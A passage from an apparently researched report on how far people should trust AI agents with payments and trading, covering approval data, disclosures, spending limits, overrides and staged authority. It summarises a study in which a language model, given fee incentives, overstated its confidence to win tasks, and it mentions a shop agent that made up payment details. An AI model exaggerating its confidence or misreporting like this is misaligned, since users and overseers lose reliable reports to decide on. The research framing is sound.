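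Even a user who reads a request carefully may not have enough information to catch a mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it. An agent's request to buy $400 of a chip maker's shares may look reasonable. It looks different if the account holds $2,500 and the agent bought $400 of shares in each of four other chip makers earlier in the week, but the user would have to remember those purchases to see the problem.

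### Letting the agent run

Programmers often stop approving individual actions as they gain experience with an agent. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's usage data show that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by about their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

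Experienced users may interrupt an agent more often without being more vigilant. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, but someone on automatic approval has to interrupt the agent to stop it, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent makes mistakes more often.

The rise in automatic approval is not a pure measure of trust, either. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's account, notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the rise may come from users discovering how to turn off a requirement they had never wanted. People who disliked the agent will also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

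Supervising an agent by interrupting it works better for programming than for payments. A programmer can often watch the agent work, run the program and restore an earlier version. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in its usage data nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A trading agent can place an order in seconds, so the trade has usually gone through by the time its owner interrupts.

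### How many mistakes get through

The effect of falling vigilance is easy to calculate:

errors that pass = payments × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If an agent gets one payment in 200 wrong, it makes five errors in 1,000 payments. An owner who catches 30% of errors, an assumed rate, would miss 3.5 of the five on average. The owner would miss about 4.3 at the testers' rate of 13.6%, and two at the 60% that Yan's participants managed.

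Now suppose an update halves the error rate to one in 400, and the owner, seeing fewer problems, pays less attention:

| Errors in 1,000 payments | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 30% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 2.5 | 10% | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0 | 2.5 |

Lower vigilance offsets part of the improvement, but this owner is still better off than before. That holds even if they stop checking altogether, because they were catching so few mistakes.

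A more reliable agent can leave its most careful users worse off, because they have much more vigilance to lose. If the original agent makes 5 errors per 1,000 payments, a user who catches 90% of them lets through only 0.5. If the better agent makes 2.5 errors but the user relaxes and catches only 30%, 1.75 get through, more than three times as many.

The owner is also likely to overestimate the improvement, because they can count only the mistakes they catch. In the third row of the table, the agent makes half as many errors as in the first, but the owner sees only a sixth as many. From the errors they catch, they would estimate an error rate of 0.025%, when the true rate is 0.25%. If they respond by letting the agent make payments of $200 instead of $20, and each missed error loses the whole payment, their expected loss over 1,000 payments rises from $70 to $450.

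## Which disclosures improve calibration

Owners who see only the mistakes they catch will overestimate their agent. Brokers and AI companies could give them better information. Companies already display profits, print warnings and let agents explain what they are doing, but such information can raise or lower people's trust in an agent without helping them tell a good agent from a bad one.

A useful disclosure raises reliance on good agents and lowers it on bad ones. Researchers can measure this by showing the disclosure to some people and not to others, then comparing how both groups treat each kind of agent:

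improvement = change in reliance on good agents − change in reliance on bad agents

Suppose half of all customers would delegate to an agent of either kind if they knew nothing about it. These invented figures show how three disclosures might score:

| Disclosure | Delegate to a good agent | Delegate to a bad agent | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | |
| A famous bank's logo | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
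| A stern warning about AI | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| A count of each agent's mistakes | 65% | 25% | 40 points |

The logo could still help customers if nearly every agent on sale were good and people were too wary of them, but it would help the seller of a bad agent just as much.

### Warnings about past performance

The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires funds that advertise past returns to warn that these don't guarantee future results. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested the warning on people who saw advertisements for funds with high past returns. Some advertisements had no warning, while others displayed it with varying prominence, according to CBS News' *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*. People who saw the standard warning were just as likely to invest as people who saw none, and they expected the same returns. A stronger warning, that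 high returns generally don't persist, seemed much more effective.

The standard warning fails even when people notice it and agree with it. In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) showed 167 people advertisements for two imaginary funds with the same average return. One fund's quarterly returns rose steadily, while the other's followed no pattern. On a nine-point scale, people's preference for the rising fund averaged 5.60 when the advertisements covered four quarters and 7.04 when they covered 11. The warning made no difference, although 81% of those who saw it could pick it out of a list afterwards.

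Participants understood the words of the warning but drew the wrong conclusion from them. They tended to agree that it meant past performance was "a helpful but uncertain indicator" (7.02 out of 9), and to disagree that it meant past performance was irrelevant (4.29). That is a natural way to read it, because an indicator can be useful without guaranteeing the outcome.

Some participants may have preferred the rising fund because irregular returns look riskier. Johnson and colleagues therefore showed another 120 people a single fund. Moving the warning to the top of the advertisement didn't help, and neither did a longer version that the SEC had proposed. The only warning that made people less keen to buy said that, according to scientific research, funds can't do better than luck and their past performance is irrelevant. The experiment couldn't show whether this warning would lead people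 to choose a better fund, because participants weren't offered one.

In a larger study, participants did have a better choice. Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021), in *Persistence is futile*, had 1,600 people in the US choose between a cheap fund and an expensive one 60 times, once for each month of real returns on US shares. Each fund's return followed the same formula:

monthly return = market return + random noise − monthly fee

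The noise averaged zero, so the cheap fund was always the better choice. Participants saw both funds' results after every round and earned a bonus based on the funds they picked. Some saw no warning and others saw the standard one. In two of the three experiments, another group read that some people invest based on past performance, but "funds with low fees have the highest ...".

| Share of choices that went to the cheap fund | No warning | Standard warning | Warning that recommends low fees |
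|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced investors, index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | not tested |
| Experienced investors, actively managed funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| People who had never bought shares, index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The warning about fees improved calibration because it led people to choose the better fund over the worse one more often. It helped inexperienced people most. The standard warning had no overall effect, and people with little financial knowledge chose the expensive fund more often after reading it.

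Experience was a poor substitute for a one-sentence warning about fees. Participants' choices of the cheap fund rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points over 60 simulated months. With the index funds, the difference in fees was 0.05 percentage points a month, while the random gap between the two funds' returns had a monthly volatility of about 2.8 points. The cheap fund therefore did better in only about 50.7% of months and had just a 55% chance of being ahead after all 60.

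Little money was at stake. Always choosing the cheap index fund added about 30 cents on average, and the typical bonus was $4.30. Participants may also have followed the advice in the sentence without understanding the reason for it. They would still have benefited, because cost was the only lasting difference between the funds.

A broker couldn't rely on a disclosure that compares agents only by cost, because the cheapest agent might misread the most orders. A warning that past performance is irrelevant would be wrong for payments, because an agent that has often paid the wrong amount will probably do so again. Past returns are a poor guide to future returns, though, so customers need one message about returns and another about mistakes.

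### What a track record should include

A track record needs a comparison. If an agent earned 12% in a year when an index fund earned 15%, a chart of the account shows a gain but not that the owner would have done better with the fund. In the German forecasting experiment, students who saw a comparison like this after every round came to use the algorithm about twice as often, though the feedback may not have been the only cause.

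Comparisons over short periods can encourage people to chase returns that came from luck. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues found that participants tended to pick whichever fund had done better in the previous month, especially when it had done better by a wide margin. A broker that shows only last month's gap between the agent and an index fund might prompt the same behaviour. A comparison since the account opened is less noisy, though it would still take decades to show skill.

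People also give the length of a record too much weight. Suppose an agent beats the market by 2% a year on average, and the gap between its returns and the market's has a volatility of 7.2% a year. Its expected t-statistic is 0.28 after four quarters and 0.46 after 11, both far below the usual threshold of 1.96. Participants in the advertising experiment were clearly keener on the rising fund when they saw 11 quarters. But both funds had records of the same length and the same average return, so the extra quarters gave participants no reason to prefer the rising one.

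Returns should also be reported after costs, because an agent that trades often can run up costs that its owner barely notices. Robinhood reported more than $1.6 billion of trading through its agent accounts, according to Finder, while the accounts held a little over $250 million in October. At an assumed average cost of 0.05% per purchase or sale, that much trading would use up about 0.3% of the money in the accounts in roughly four months. The trading total may overstate how much money changed hands, because it is a notional figure and agents can now trade options.

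Printing the cost may not be enough. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues review earlier experiments in which converting fees from percentages into dollars had only a limited effect. In one of them, even financially literate Harvard staff favoured expensive index funds with better past returns, although all the funds tracked the same index. The sentence about low fees may have worked because people learned from it what to do with the number.

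An account's worst fall is useful when the record includes a crash, but it can be falsely reassuring when the record is short. The agent in the earlier example, which had small, steady gains and a rare 40% loss, would probably show a worst fall of zero for its first two years. A company that reports this figure should also state whether the market fell sharply during the period.

A fair record must also include failures, which an owner can hide by accident. Suppose someone deletes four agents that lost $80, $50, $40 and $10, then keeps a fifth that has made $90. The app shows a gain of $90, but the owner has lost $90 across all five agents. A broker could prevent this by keeping deleted agents in the account's overall result.

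### Stated confidence

If an agent reports that it is 95% sure of one payment and only 60% sure of another, its owner can check the second and let the first go through. Honest confidence reports would therefore help people decide which tasks to trust an agent with, as well as which agent to choose.

An agent that benefits when people use it has a reason to exaggerate. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who can either do a task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay an agent a fee to attempt it. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user should delegate when:

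chance of success > 1 − (cost of doing it herself − agent's fee) / value of the task

Suppose a completed task is worth $100, doing it by hand takes $30 worth of the user's time, and the agent charges $5. The user should delegate if the agent has more than a 75% chance of success.

In this model, users can't rely on agents to report honestly. If the user believes every report, she blames bad luck when a task fails after a confident report. The agent can then exaggerate without damaging its reputation, and each exaggeration may earn it a fee. The more the user trusts the agent's honesty, the safer it is for the agent to exaggerate. The user also learns nothing about the agent from tasks she keeps for herself, because she never finds out whether it would have failed.

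To test this, the researchers put a language model in the agent's role. They gave it the true chance of success on each task and varied its reputation and how heavily it weighted immediate fees over later ones, for 100 combinations. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks where it was likely to succeed, but also on 56% of those where it would probably fail. Because it had been given the true chances, its exaggeration came from the incentives and not from misjudging its ability.

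In the example above, suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. If an honest agent reports that it is confident, the chance of success is 90%. If the agent exaggerates as often as the model did, the chance after a confident report is only about 72%, and the user would do better to complete the task herself.

| Agent and user | Average gain per task compared with having no agent |
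|---|---|
| Honest agent | $7.50 |
| Exaggerating agent, user who believes it | −$2.43 |
| Exaggerating agent, user who knows how often it exaggerates | $0 |

The user who knows about the exaggeration avoids a loss, but only by doing every task herself. She can't recover the $7.50, because she can no longer tell which confident reports to believe.

Across the cases Arghal and colleagues simulated, a user who believed an agent's exaggerated reports lost 68% of the benefit that an honest agent would have provided. Even a user who fully understood the agent's behaviour could have avoided only 29% of that loss. The simulated users followed mathematical rules, so real people might lose more or less.

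A general warning that agents exaggerate could also leave users worse off. When every agent exaggerated and more than 73% were highly capable, a user who believed the reports did better than a sophisticated user who started with mistaken beliefs, because the sophisticated user turned down too many good agents. But unless at least 64% of agents were highly capable, the user who believed the reports was worse off than with no agent.

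The exaggeration also appeared when the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Asked directly, it gave an average confidence of 82% and was right 73% of the time. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones:

| | Asked directly | In the game |
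|---|---|---|
| Extra confidence in correct answers, compared with wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when it reported at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The researchers' instructions gave the model a financial reason to exaggerate, and a commercial trading agent may have no such instructions. But training could accidentally create a similar incentive if it rewards a model for being used or liked. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warns that badly designed reward functions could lead an AI agent to act against investors' interests.

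A broker can check confidence reports against what happened. For payments and other tasks with a clear right answer, it could give each report a penalty:

penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

An agent can be penalized by the squared difference between the chance of success it reports and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent with a 40% chance of success has an average penalty of 0.24 if it reports 40%, and 0.49 if it reports 90%. Reporting the true chance gives the lowest average penalty. A broker could then show customers how often the agent has been right when it claimed to be sure. An agent that was really right 90% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of making eight or more mistakes in 30 attempts, so a false claim of 90% can be detected within weeks.

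For investment returns, a range is more useful than a single confidence figure. An agent that earns 3% a year above cash with a volatility of 15% should return between about −5.3% and 5.8% relative to cash in four months out of five. An owner who knows this in advance can see that losing 5% in a month is ordinary. A company could make the range too narrow to look impressive, but owners can easily check it against the returns. If returns fall outside an 80% range in at least six of the first 12 months, the range is almost certainly wrong, because that would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

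### Explanations

An explanation can help users check an agent's decision, but it can also just make the decision easier to accept, as the Bayreuth chatbot's fluent explanations did when it promoted the worse fund.

Suppose an owner has told an agent never to put more than 10% of the account into one company, and the agent proposes buying $300 more of a chip maker's shares. The agent could explain that the purchase would raise the holding from 8% of the account to 14%, which is above the limit. That would be more useful than explaining that the company has strong momentum and leads a growing market, which the owner can't easily check and which has nothing to do with the limit.

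The second explanation makes checking worthwhile. If one order in 100 breaks the limit and catching it saves $30 on average, each check is worth 30 cents. Looking up the holding and working out the percentage might take three minutes, or $1 of the owner's time at $20 an hour. Reading the two percentages in the second explanation takes ten seconds, or about 6 cents.

The broker should calculate those percentages from the account itself, because an agent that has misunderstood the limit will probably repeat the mistake in its explanation. A language model's explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe what led to the order.

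Letting people see and change an agent's plan has drawbacks as well as benefits. In the experiment by He and colleagues, editing fixed just over a tenth of the flawed currency orders but spoiled about a fifth of the alarm settings that would have been right. If those two tasks were typical, editing would improve results overall only if more than about 60% of plans were flawed. That estimate is weak because it rests on two tasks and an old model, but the same trade-off will arise wherever users can override an agent that was right.

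An explanation would probably help most when it points out a possible mistake. A short note that an order breaks the owner's limit might do this, while a persuasive paragraph attached to every order could make good and bad orders look equally sensible.

### The provider's interests

Customers also need to know whether the company profits from what the agent does. A general statement that it profits may not help them. In the Bayreuth experiment, investors who knew that a bank would profit from their choice, but not which fund it favoured, followed its chatbot as readily as a neutral one.

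People can respond to a more specific disclosure. In the Swedish experiment, participants knew exactly how the finance professional would earn money, and 9 percentage points more of them delegated when the professional shared their payoff than when the professional earned a flat fee. The more specific disclosure is a plausible explanation for the different results in the two experiments, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

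If a broker wrote, "We may earn revenue from your agent's trades," that would be true of every agent, so it couldn't help a customer tell which one trades too much. "Your agent made 46 trades this month, and we earned $2 from them" could help, because the figures would differ between agents. At the same rate, an agent that made two trades would have earned the broker about 9 cents. A high figure wouldn't prove that an agent trades too much, though, because some good strategies need frequent trades.

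Disclosure also doesn't remove the incentive. In the simulations of exaggerated confidence, most of the harm remained even when the user knew exactly how the agent behaved. A customer who learns that an agent's maker profits from heavy use knows to be suspicious, but still doesn't know which of the agent's recommendations are sound.

### Who is responsible

Robinhood leaves any losses with the customer, and it stated in its launch announcement that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents that customers connect. According to Finder, the same applies to the agents in Robinhood's own app.

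This disclosure can't help a customer choose between agents, because it is identical for all of them, but it could help them decide how much to check. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 200 wrong and each mistake costs $500. The expected loss on an unchecked payment is $2.50, but a customer who wrongly assumes that the broker stops 80% of mistakes would put it at 50 cents. If checking takes $2 worth of attention and catches every mistake, it is worthwhile, but that customer would conclude that it isn't.

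Robinhood also offers to look into disputes, and its support team can compare what the customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did. Robinhood could make this comparison routinely and show customers how many orders went wrong, which would be far more useful than a statement that mistakes are possible.

A warning on the order screen won't reach someone whose agent places orders while they sleep. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees testing its in-app agent before release, says that testers who turn off approvals or set up automatic tasks may not see the prices, disclosures and confirmations normally shown when placing a trade. Automatic tasks can run as often as every minute. The information remains available elsewhere in the account, but the agreement makes the user responsible for finding it. The terms for ordinary customers may differ, but any agent that trades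 unattended creates the same problem, so its owner needs the important information before handing over control and again in a regular statement.

A disclaimer doesn't settle who is legally responsible. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, says it is unclear under US law whether an agent that recommends or places trades is giving investment advice, which would normally bring legal duties. If it is, the adviser could be the company that built the agent, the broker that connected it, or the firm that licensed it to customers. The lawyers expect the SEC may decide case by case, with years of litigation to follow.

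Some rules also depend on what a person intended. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order while intending to cancel it before it can be filled. If an agent places and cancels orders this way without its owner's knowledge, it is unclear whose intention counts. Robinhood's customers accept "all risk" for their agents' orders, which, according to LexBlog, suggests that they could even be responsible if an agent breaks the law.

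Seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives put these issues to the SEC on 23 June 2026. In their letter, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues asked 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July. Several bear directly on how much customers should trust a broker's agent:

- whether a broker's usual duties, including the duty to act in a customer's best interest when making recommendations, still apply when the customer uses an outside agent
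- whether agents or their developers must act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest
- whether the SEC has required or recommended protections such as order limits, trade approvals, transaction logs and a process for disputes

The letter also urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software. Foster and Sherman worry that the data used to train a model could make it favour certain companies or products, and that many agents trained on similar data might all trade in the same direction. A customer can't detect either problem by checking that their own orders went through correctly.

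FINRA has also been looking at agents that act without a person checking them. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA invited brokers to describe how they use AI agents and said the discussion would inform future guidance. After Robinhood announced its in-app agents in September, Finder still described the regulatory framework as unfinished.

How much trust an agent deserves could depend on the broker's obligations as well as the agent's software. A broker that must act in the customer's interest and pay for certain failures has a reason to test agents before offering them. If customers bear every loss, they have less reason to assume that anyone has tested them.

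### A monthly statement

The table below shows what a broker could send to someone who put $2,000 into an agent's account in May. The figures are invented, but some evidence supports including each line.

| Line in the statement | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| "Your agent cost $9 this month, or 0.45% of your $2,000. An index fund would have cost about 17 cents." | Weiss-Cohen and colleagues found that people chose better funds when a warning directed them to fees. |
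| "High returns usually don't last. Low costs are a better guide to future returns." | Mercer and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues found that blunt warnings worked better than the standard one. |
| "Since May, your agents have made $122, including the two you deleted. An index fund would have made $160." | The German students used a better algorithm more often when they could see what it would have earned them. |
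| "One of 46 orders this month did not match your instructions. Since May, the total is three of 260." | Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues revised their opinion of an AI in the right direction after seeing its mistakes. |
| "We earned $2 from your agent's trades this month. We would have earned less if it had traded less." | The Swedish participants took account of how an adviser earned money when they knew the details. |

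The evidence is strongest for the first two lines, though it comes from funds, not AI agents. The statement leaves out the agent's own confidence, which it may exaggerate, and its reasons for each trade, which may persuade users more than they inform them. It also leaves out the range of likely returns and the worst fall. Both can be accurate, but that doesn't show that people will use them well.

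A broker could test the statement by sending it to a random half of its customers and measuring whether they moved money from worse agents to better ones. It would have to rank the agents by mistakes and costs, because ranking them by skill would take decades of returns. It would need about 3,200 people, with roughly 800 owners of good agents and 800 owners of bad ones in each half, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement. Robinhood has more than enough agent accounts to try it.

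## Limits, approvals, overrides and refunds

Better information can change what customers believe about an agent. A spending limit can change how far they should rely on it even if their beliefs stay the same, because a smaller possible loss calls for less trust. A simple rule captures the choice:

delegate if expected gain > probability of failure × maximum loss

Suppose an agent saves its owner $3 worth of time on each purchase, and the owner thinks one purchase in 200 will go wrong. The agent can spend from an account that holds $2,000.

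| | No limit | $200 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss | $2,000 | $200 |
| Probability of failure × maximum loss | $10 | $1 |
| Expected gain | $3 | $3 |
| Delegate? | No | Yes |
| Highest failure rate worth accepting | 0.15% | 1.5% |

The owner has the same opinion of the agent in both columns, but should delegate only with the limit. An agent that fails 1% of the time is reliable enough to have access to $200, but not to the whole account. The limit lowers the standard the agent has to meet, but doesn't help anyone tell a good agent from a bad one.

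The rule for setting a spending limit is cautious because it counts every failure as the worst possible one. If one purchase in 200 goes wrong and a mistake usually costs $60, the average loss is 30 cents a purchase, and the owner could delegate without a limit unless a rare, very large loss would ruin them. The limit also has to cover total spending, since an agent that may spend $200 at a time can empty a $2,000 account in ten purchases.

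Investors gain less from a limit. Suppose an agent with $2,000 is expected to earn $60 more than its owner would, but has a 5% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $50. Cutting the account to $200 reduces the expected gain to $6 and the expected loss to $5, so the ratio between them stays the same. The smaller account is still useful to someone who couldn't afford to lose $1,000, or who wants to risk less money while checking whether the agent follows instructions.

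A limit must also match the way an agent can fail. Wheeler and colleagues cite a deployment in which an AI agent ran a small shop for a month. It made up payment details, priced goods below cost and let customers talk it into unjustified discounts. A minimum price could have stopped the agent from selling too cheaply, but a spending cap would not have.

### Small adjustments

People also seem to value control for its own sake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), a follow-up to the same researchers' work on forecasting errors, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers. In the first of three experiments, 288 people predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy,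 and an average error of 17.5 percentiles would have earned $2.

One group of participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. A second group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule the model for 10 of the 20 students. A fourth group saw every forecast and could use it as much as they liked.

Participants were much more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. In the second experiment, the size of the permitted change made little difference, so people seemed to want some control rather than a lot. They had a similar preference when the forecasts came from an earlier participant with no expertise. This fits the laboratory evidence that people are reluctant to hand decisions to humans as well as machines.

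In the third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were also more likely to believe that the algorithm forecast better than they did. They were right, but the adjustments gave them no new evidence for this belief. A trading app that lets its customers make small changes might raise their opinion of a bad agent in the same way.

In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (2021), Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues repeated the test with share prices. Over ten rounds, 157 students at Ostfalia University in Germany forecast the price of one share, which averaged about €100. Before starting, each student chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or an algorithm's. One group could change each of the algorithm's forecasts by up to €5. Another could choose once how much weight the algorithm gave to market sentiment.

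| Influence over the algorithm | Students who chose it | Its average error after any changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | €13.40 |
| Change each forecast by up to €5 | 69% | €13.52 |
| Choose the weight given to sentiment | 58% | €13.30 |

Students who relied on their own forecasts were off by €18.28 on average. Those allowed to change the algorithm's forecasts changed them by only €2.11 on average. They earned about one cent less than students who used the algorithm unchanged, while choosing the algorithm was worth about a euro.

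The increase from 44% to 69% was statistically significant, but the increase to 58% was not. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over results. Their data don't show that a say over results works better than a say over the design, because the gap between 69% and 58% could easily be chance. The researchers had told students that sentiment influenced the price less than the other factors did, which may have made the design choice seem less important. The study leaves open whether a trading agent's customers would be content to write the strategy or would insist on changing the orders too.

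### Rejecting any trade

Gaudeul and Giannetti gave people much more freedom to interfere in their three-week experiment. The 409 participants, mostly students at the University of Pisa, could trade three imaginary stocks three times a day. They spent one week trading alone and another with an algorithm, then chose whether to use the algorithm in the third. The researchers paid each participant the final value of their portfolio from one randomly chosen week.

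Each stock was in either a good state, with a 70% chance of rising in any round, or a bad state, with a 30% chance. It had an 80% chance of staying in the same state for the next round, so a stock that had just risen was slightly more likely to rise again. An active algorithm took advantage of this by holding the stocks that were probably in a good state and selling the rest. A passive algorithm did nothing, which at least limited the disposition effect. Each algorithm had control in every second round. Only some participants could override the algorithm.

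| Adopted the algorithm in week three | No override | Override allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Passive algorithm | 27.4% | 37.0% |
| Active algorithm | 39.6% | 43.4% |

Among people who had used an algorithm in the week just before choosing, the active algorithm was about 20 percentage points more popular than the passive one. Gaudeul and Giannetti had expected people to prefer the passive algorithm because it took little control away from them. In the same group, the option to override raised adoption by about 10 points. That effect is well beyond chance in their regression, but not in a simple comparison of the same people, where a gap that large would arise by luck about one time in nine. Among people who had used the algorithm two weeks earlier, the active version was no more popular, and overrides made less difference.

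Of those who declined to use the algorithm, 40% said their main reason was that they liked to keep control. Another 25% thought it would reduce their performance, and 18% said they enjoyed trading. Among adopters, 48% expected better performance, and 31% wanted to free their time or their mind. More cautious people were more likely to adopt it.

Participants were also more likely to adopt an algorithm when they had been unlucky in their own recent trades. The quarter with the lowest success rate adopted one 46% of the time, compared with 31% for the quarter with the highest. Even the active algorithm was right in only 54.8% of its decisions.

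Participants also used their overrides badly. In the first week they rejected 21.9% of the active algorithm's decisions and 12.0% of the passive one's, although the active algorithm was the one they should have left alone. Gaudeul and Giannetti scored trading from −1 (the worst possible strategy) to +1 (the best). People without an algorithm averaged 0.02. Those with the active algorithm averaged 0.55 if they couldn't override it and 0.32 if they could, so overriding lost about 44% of the improvement over trading without an algorithm.

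### When an override is worth its cost

An override can bring in more users and make the algorithm less useful to each of them. Its overall effect depends on both:

total benefit = share of people who adopt × benefit that each adopter keeps

The two experiments come out differently:

| | Adoption without changes | Adoption with changes | Share of the algorithm's advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
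| Gubaydullina and colleagues, changes of up to €5 | 44% | 69% | about 98% |
| Gaudeul and Giannetti, active algorithm, any decision | 40% | 43% | about 56% |

In the share-price experiment, the option to make changes raised the total benefit by about half. In the trading experiment, it cut the benefit by more than a third, and adoption would have needed to reach about 70% to make up for the overrides. Gaudeul and Giannetti still recommend letting people reject trades, because users with that option traded better than people with no algorithm.

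The second calculation may be too pessimistic because it uses the overrides of everyone who had the algorithm in the first week, including people who later rejected it. Those who adopted it may have interfered less. But frequent intervention can also reduce real investors' returns. The Chinese lenders who varied their use of a robo-adviser most earned slightly less than steadier users.

The two results suggest letting people make small changes while restricting large ones, at least when the algorithm is known to make better decisions than they do. The owner of a trading agent rarely knows that. If the agent is bad, any override that stops one of its trades may help, and a company that restricted overrides would make it harder for customers to stop bad trades. Owners therefore always need a way to stop the agent completely, and the case for restricting overrides applies only to individual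 decisions.

### Which actions people want to approve

Overrides in these experiments applied to one kind of decision, repeated many times. An AI agent may read a file, recommend a purchase and pay for it in the same session, and people don't want the same amount of control over all three.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages from the user's computer. After each of five tasks, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

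| Task | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the only task in which the agent's action reached another person and couldn't be undone. OpenClaw sent it without showing a preview. All 20 students objected, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

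Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for this reaction, in which people regret that the agent acted without permission, even if they think it did the job well. A milder form also appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file.

The study is too small and too uniform to show how common this regret is. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and none of the tasks involved a payment. The email also had the lowest rating for success, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the lost trust may have come from a poorer result. The researchers also can't tell whether students were reacting to an action being irreversible or to other people seeing it. A payment to a landlord is both irreversible and visible, while a share purchase is hard to reverse but won't be seen by anyone the owner knows. Owners might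 therefore be less bothered by an unapproved trade than by an unapproved email, even if the trade costs them more.

### More involvement, no better judgement

Letting users edit an agent's plan or supervise its actions doesn't necessarily help them judge the result. He and colleagues, whose agent left out half of a currency order, also measured trust calibration among their 248 participants. They counted a judgement as calibrated if the participant trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one. Across the six tasks, between 64% and 66% of judgements were calibrated, whether participants only watched, edited the plan, supervised each action, or both edited and supervised.

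One task was a simulated credit card payment of $12,000. The agent completed it correctly 78% of the time when it worked alone, 72% when participants supervised each action and 66% when they edited the plan. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that participants' involvement made the payment less accurate, but it gives no sign of a benefit either.

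Most participants trusted the agent's payment plan, which the researchers had rated as imperfect. By the researchers' measure, only 11% to 21% of participants had calibrated trust in the plan. This measure is too harsh, because the plan usually led to the correct payment, and participants who trusted it were often right to expect that.

Supervision did help in the task of planning a trip to Japan, raising correct results from 6% to 23%. The agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and participants could compare the two. In the currency task, they had to notice that a trade was missing.

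Editing plans also made participants feel more mentally burdened, rushed and frustrated, and supervising the actions took more work. People with more experience of automated assistants were, if anything, slightly worse at judging the results. The researchers conclude that a system should involve users where a task needs it rather than apply the same procedure to every task.

### Controls that leave ordinary decisions alone

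A control avoids the trade-off between adoption and performance if it reassures owners without inviting them to reverse good decisions. A limit set in advance does this, because it doesn't affect what the agent does within the limit and it works while the owner is asleep. The evidence from people is indirect, though, because the forecasting experiments restricted how far participants could change the algorithm, not how much an algorithm could spend.

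Showing the owner a preview only before irreversible actions would interrupt them far less than asking them to approve everything. If 10 of an agent's 100 actions are payments and each decision takes eight seconds, the owner spends 80 seconds approving just the payments, compared with more than 13 minutes approving every action. Pochampally and colleagues propose such previews, along with separate permissions for each type of action, but tested neither. Asking less often may not be enough to make people careful, since participants in Yan's experiment still approved nearly half of an assistant's unnecessary actions when an automated reviewer had already handled the safe ones.

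Another proposal is a cooling-off period, whose value depends on the task. Waiting a day to pay an invoice due in two weeks does almost no harm, and it gives the owner time to cancel a payment of $2,500 that should have been $250. But a delay can spoil a trade. In Gaudeul and Giannetti's market, carrying out the active algorithm's decisions one round late would have cut its success rate from 54.8% to about 52.9%, a loss of 40% of its edge over a coin toss.

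The delay could instead apply to the owner. For example, an owner who wants to double an agent's account after a good month might have to wait a week before the money moves. A cooling-off period should never delay an order to stop the agent, because a faulty agent could keep losing money.

Staged authority means starting an agent with a low limit and raising it as the agent builds a good record. This too is a proposal, but the arithmetic gives a rough timetable. The rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/n after n clean payments, so the rule for delegating gives:

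highest limit = gain per payment × n / 3

With a gain of $3 per payment, the limit in dollars equals the number of clean payments. The owner could allow $30 after 30 payments and $200 after 200, but would need 2,000 before giving the agent access to the whole account. Someone with good evidence from other users could raise the limit faster.

When an agent's spending limit rises in stages, the owner needs to check its payments most carefully at the start, when mistakes lose the least money. This works only if they do check, because each mistake they miss counts as a clean payment and raises the limit. The limit should also drop when the provider changes the model.

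### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

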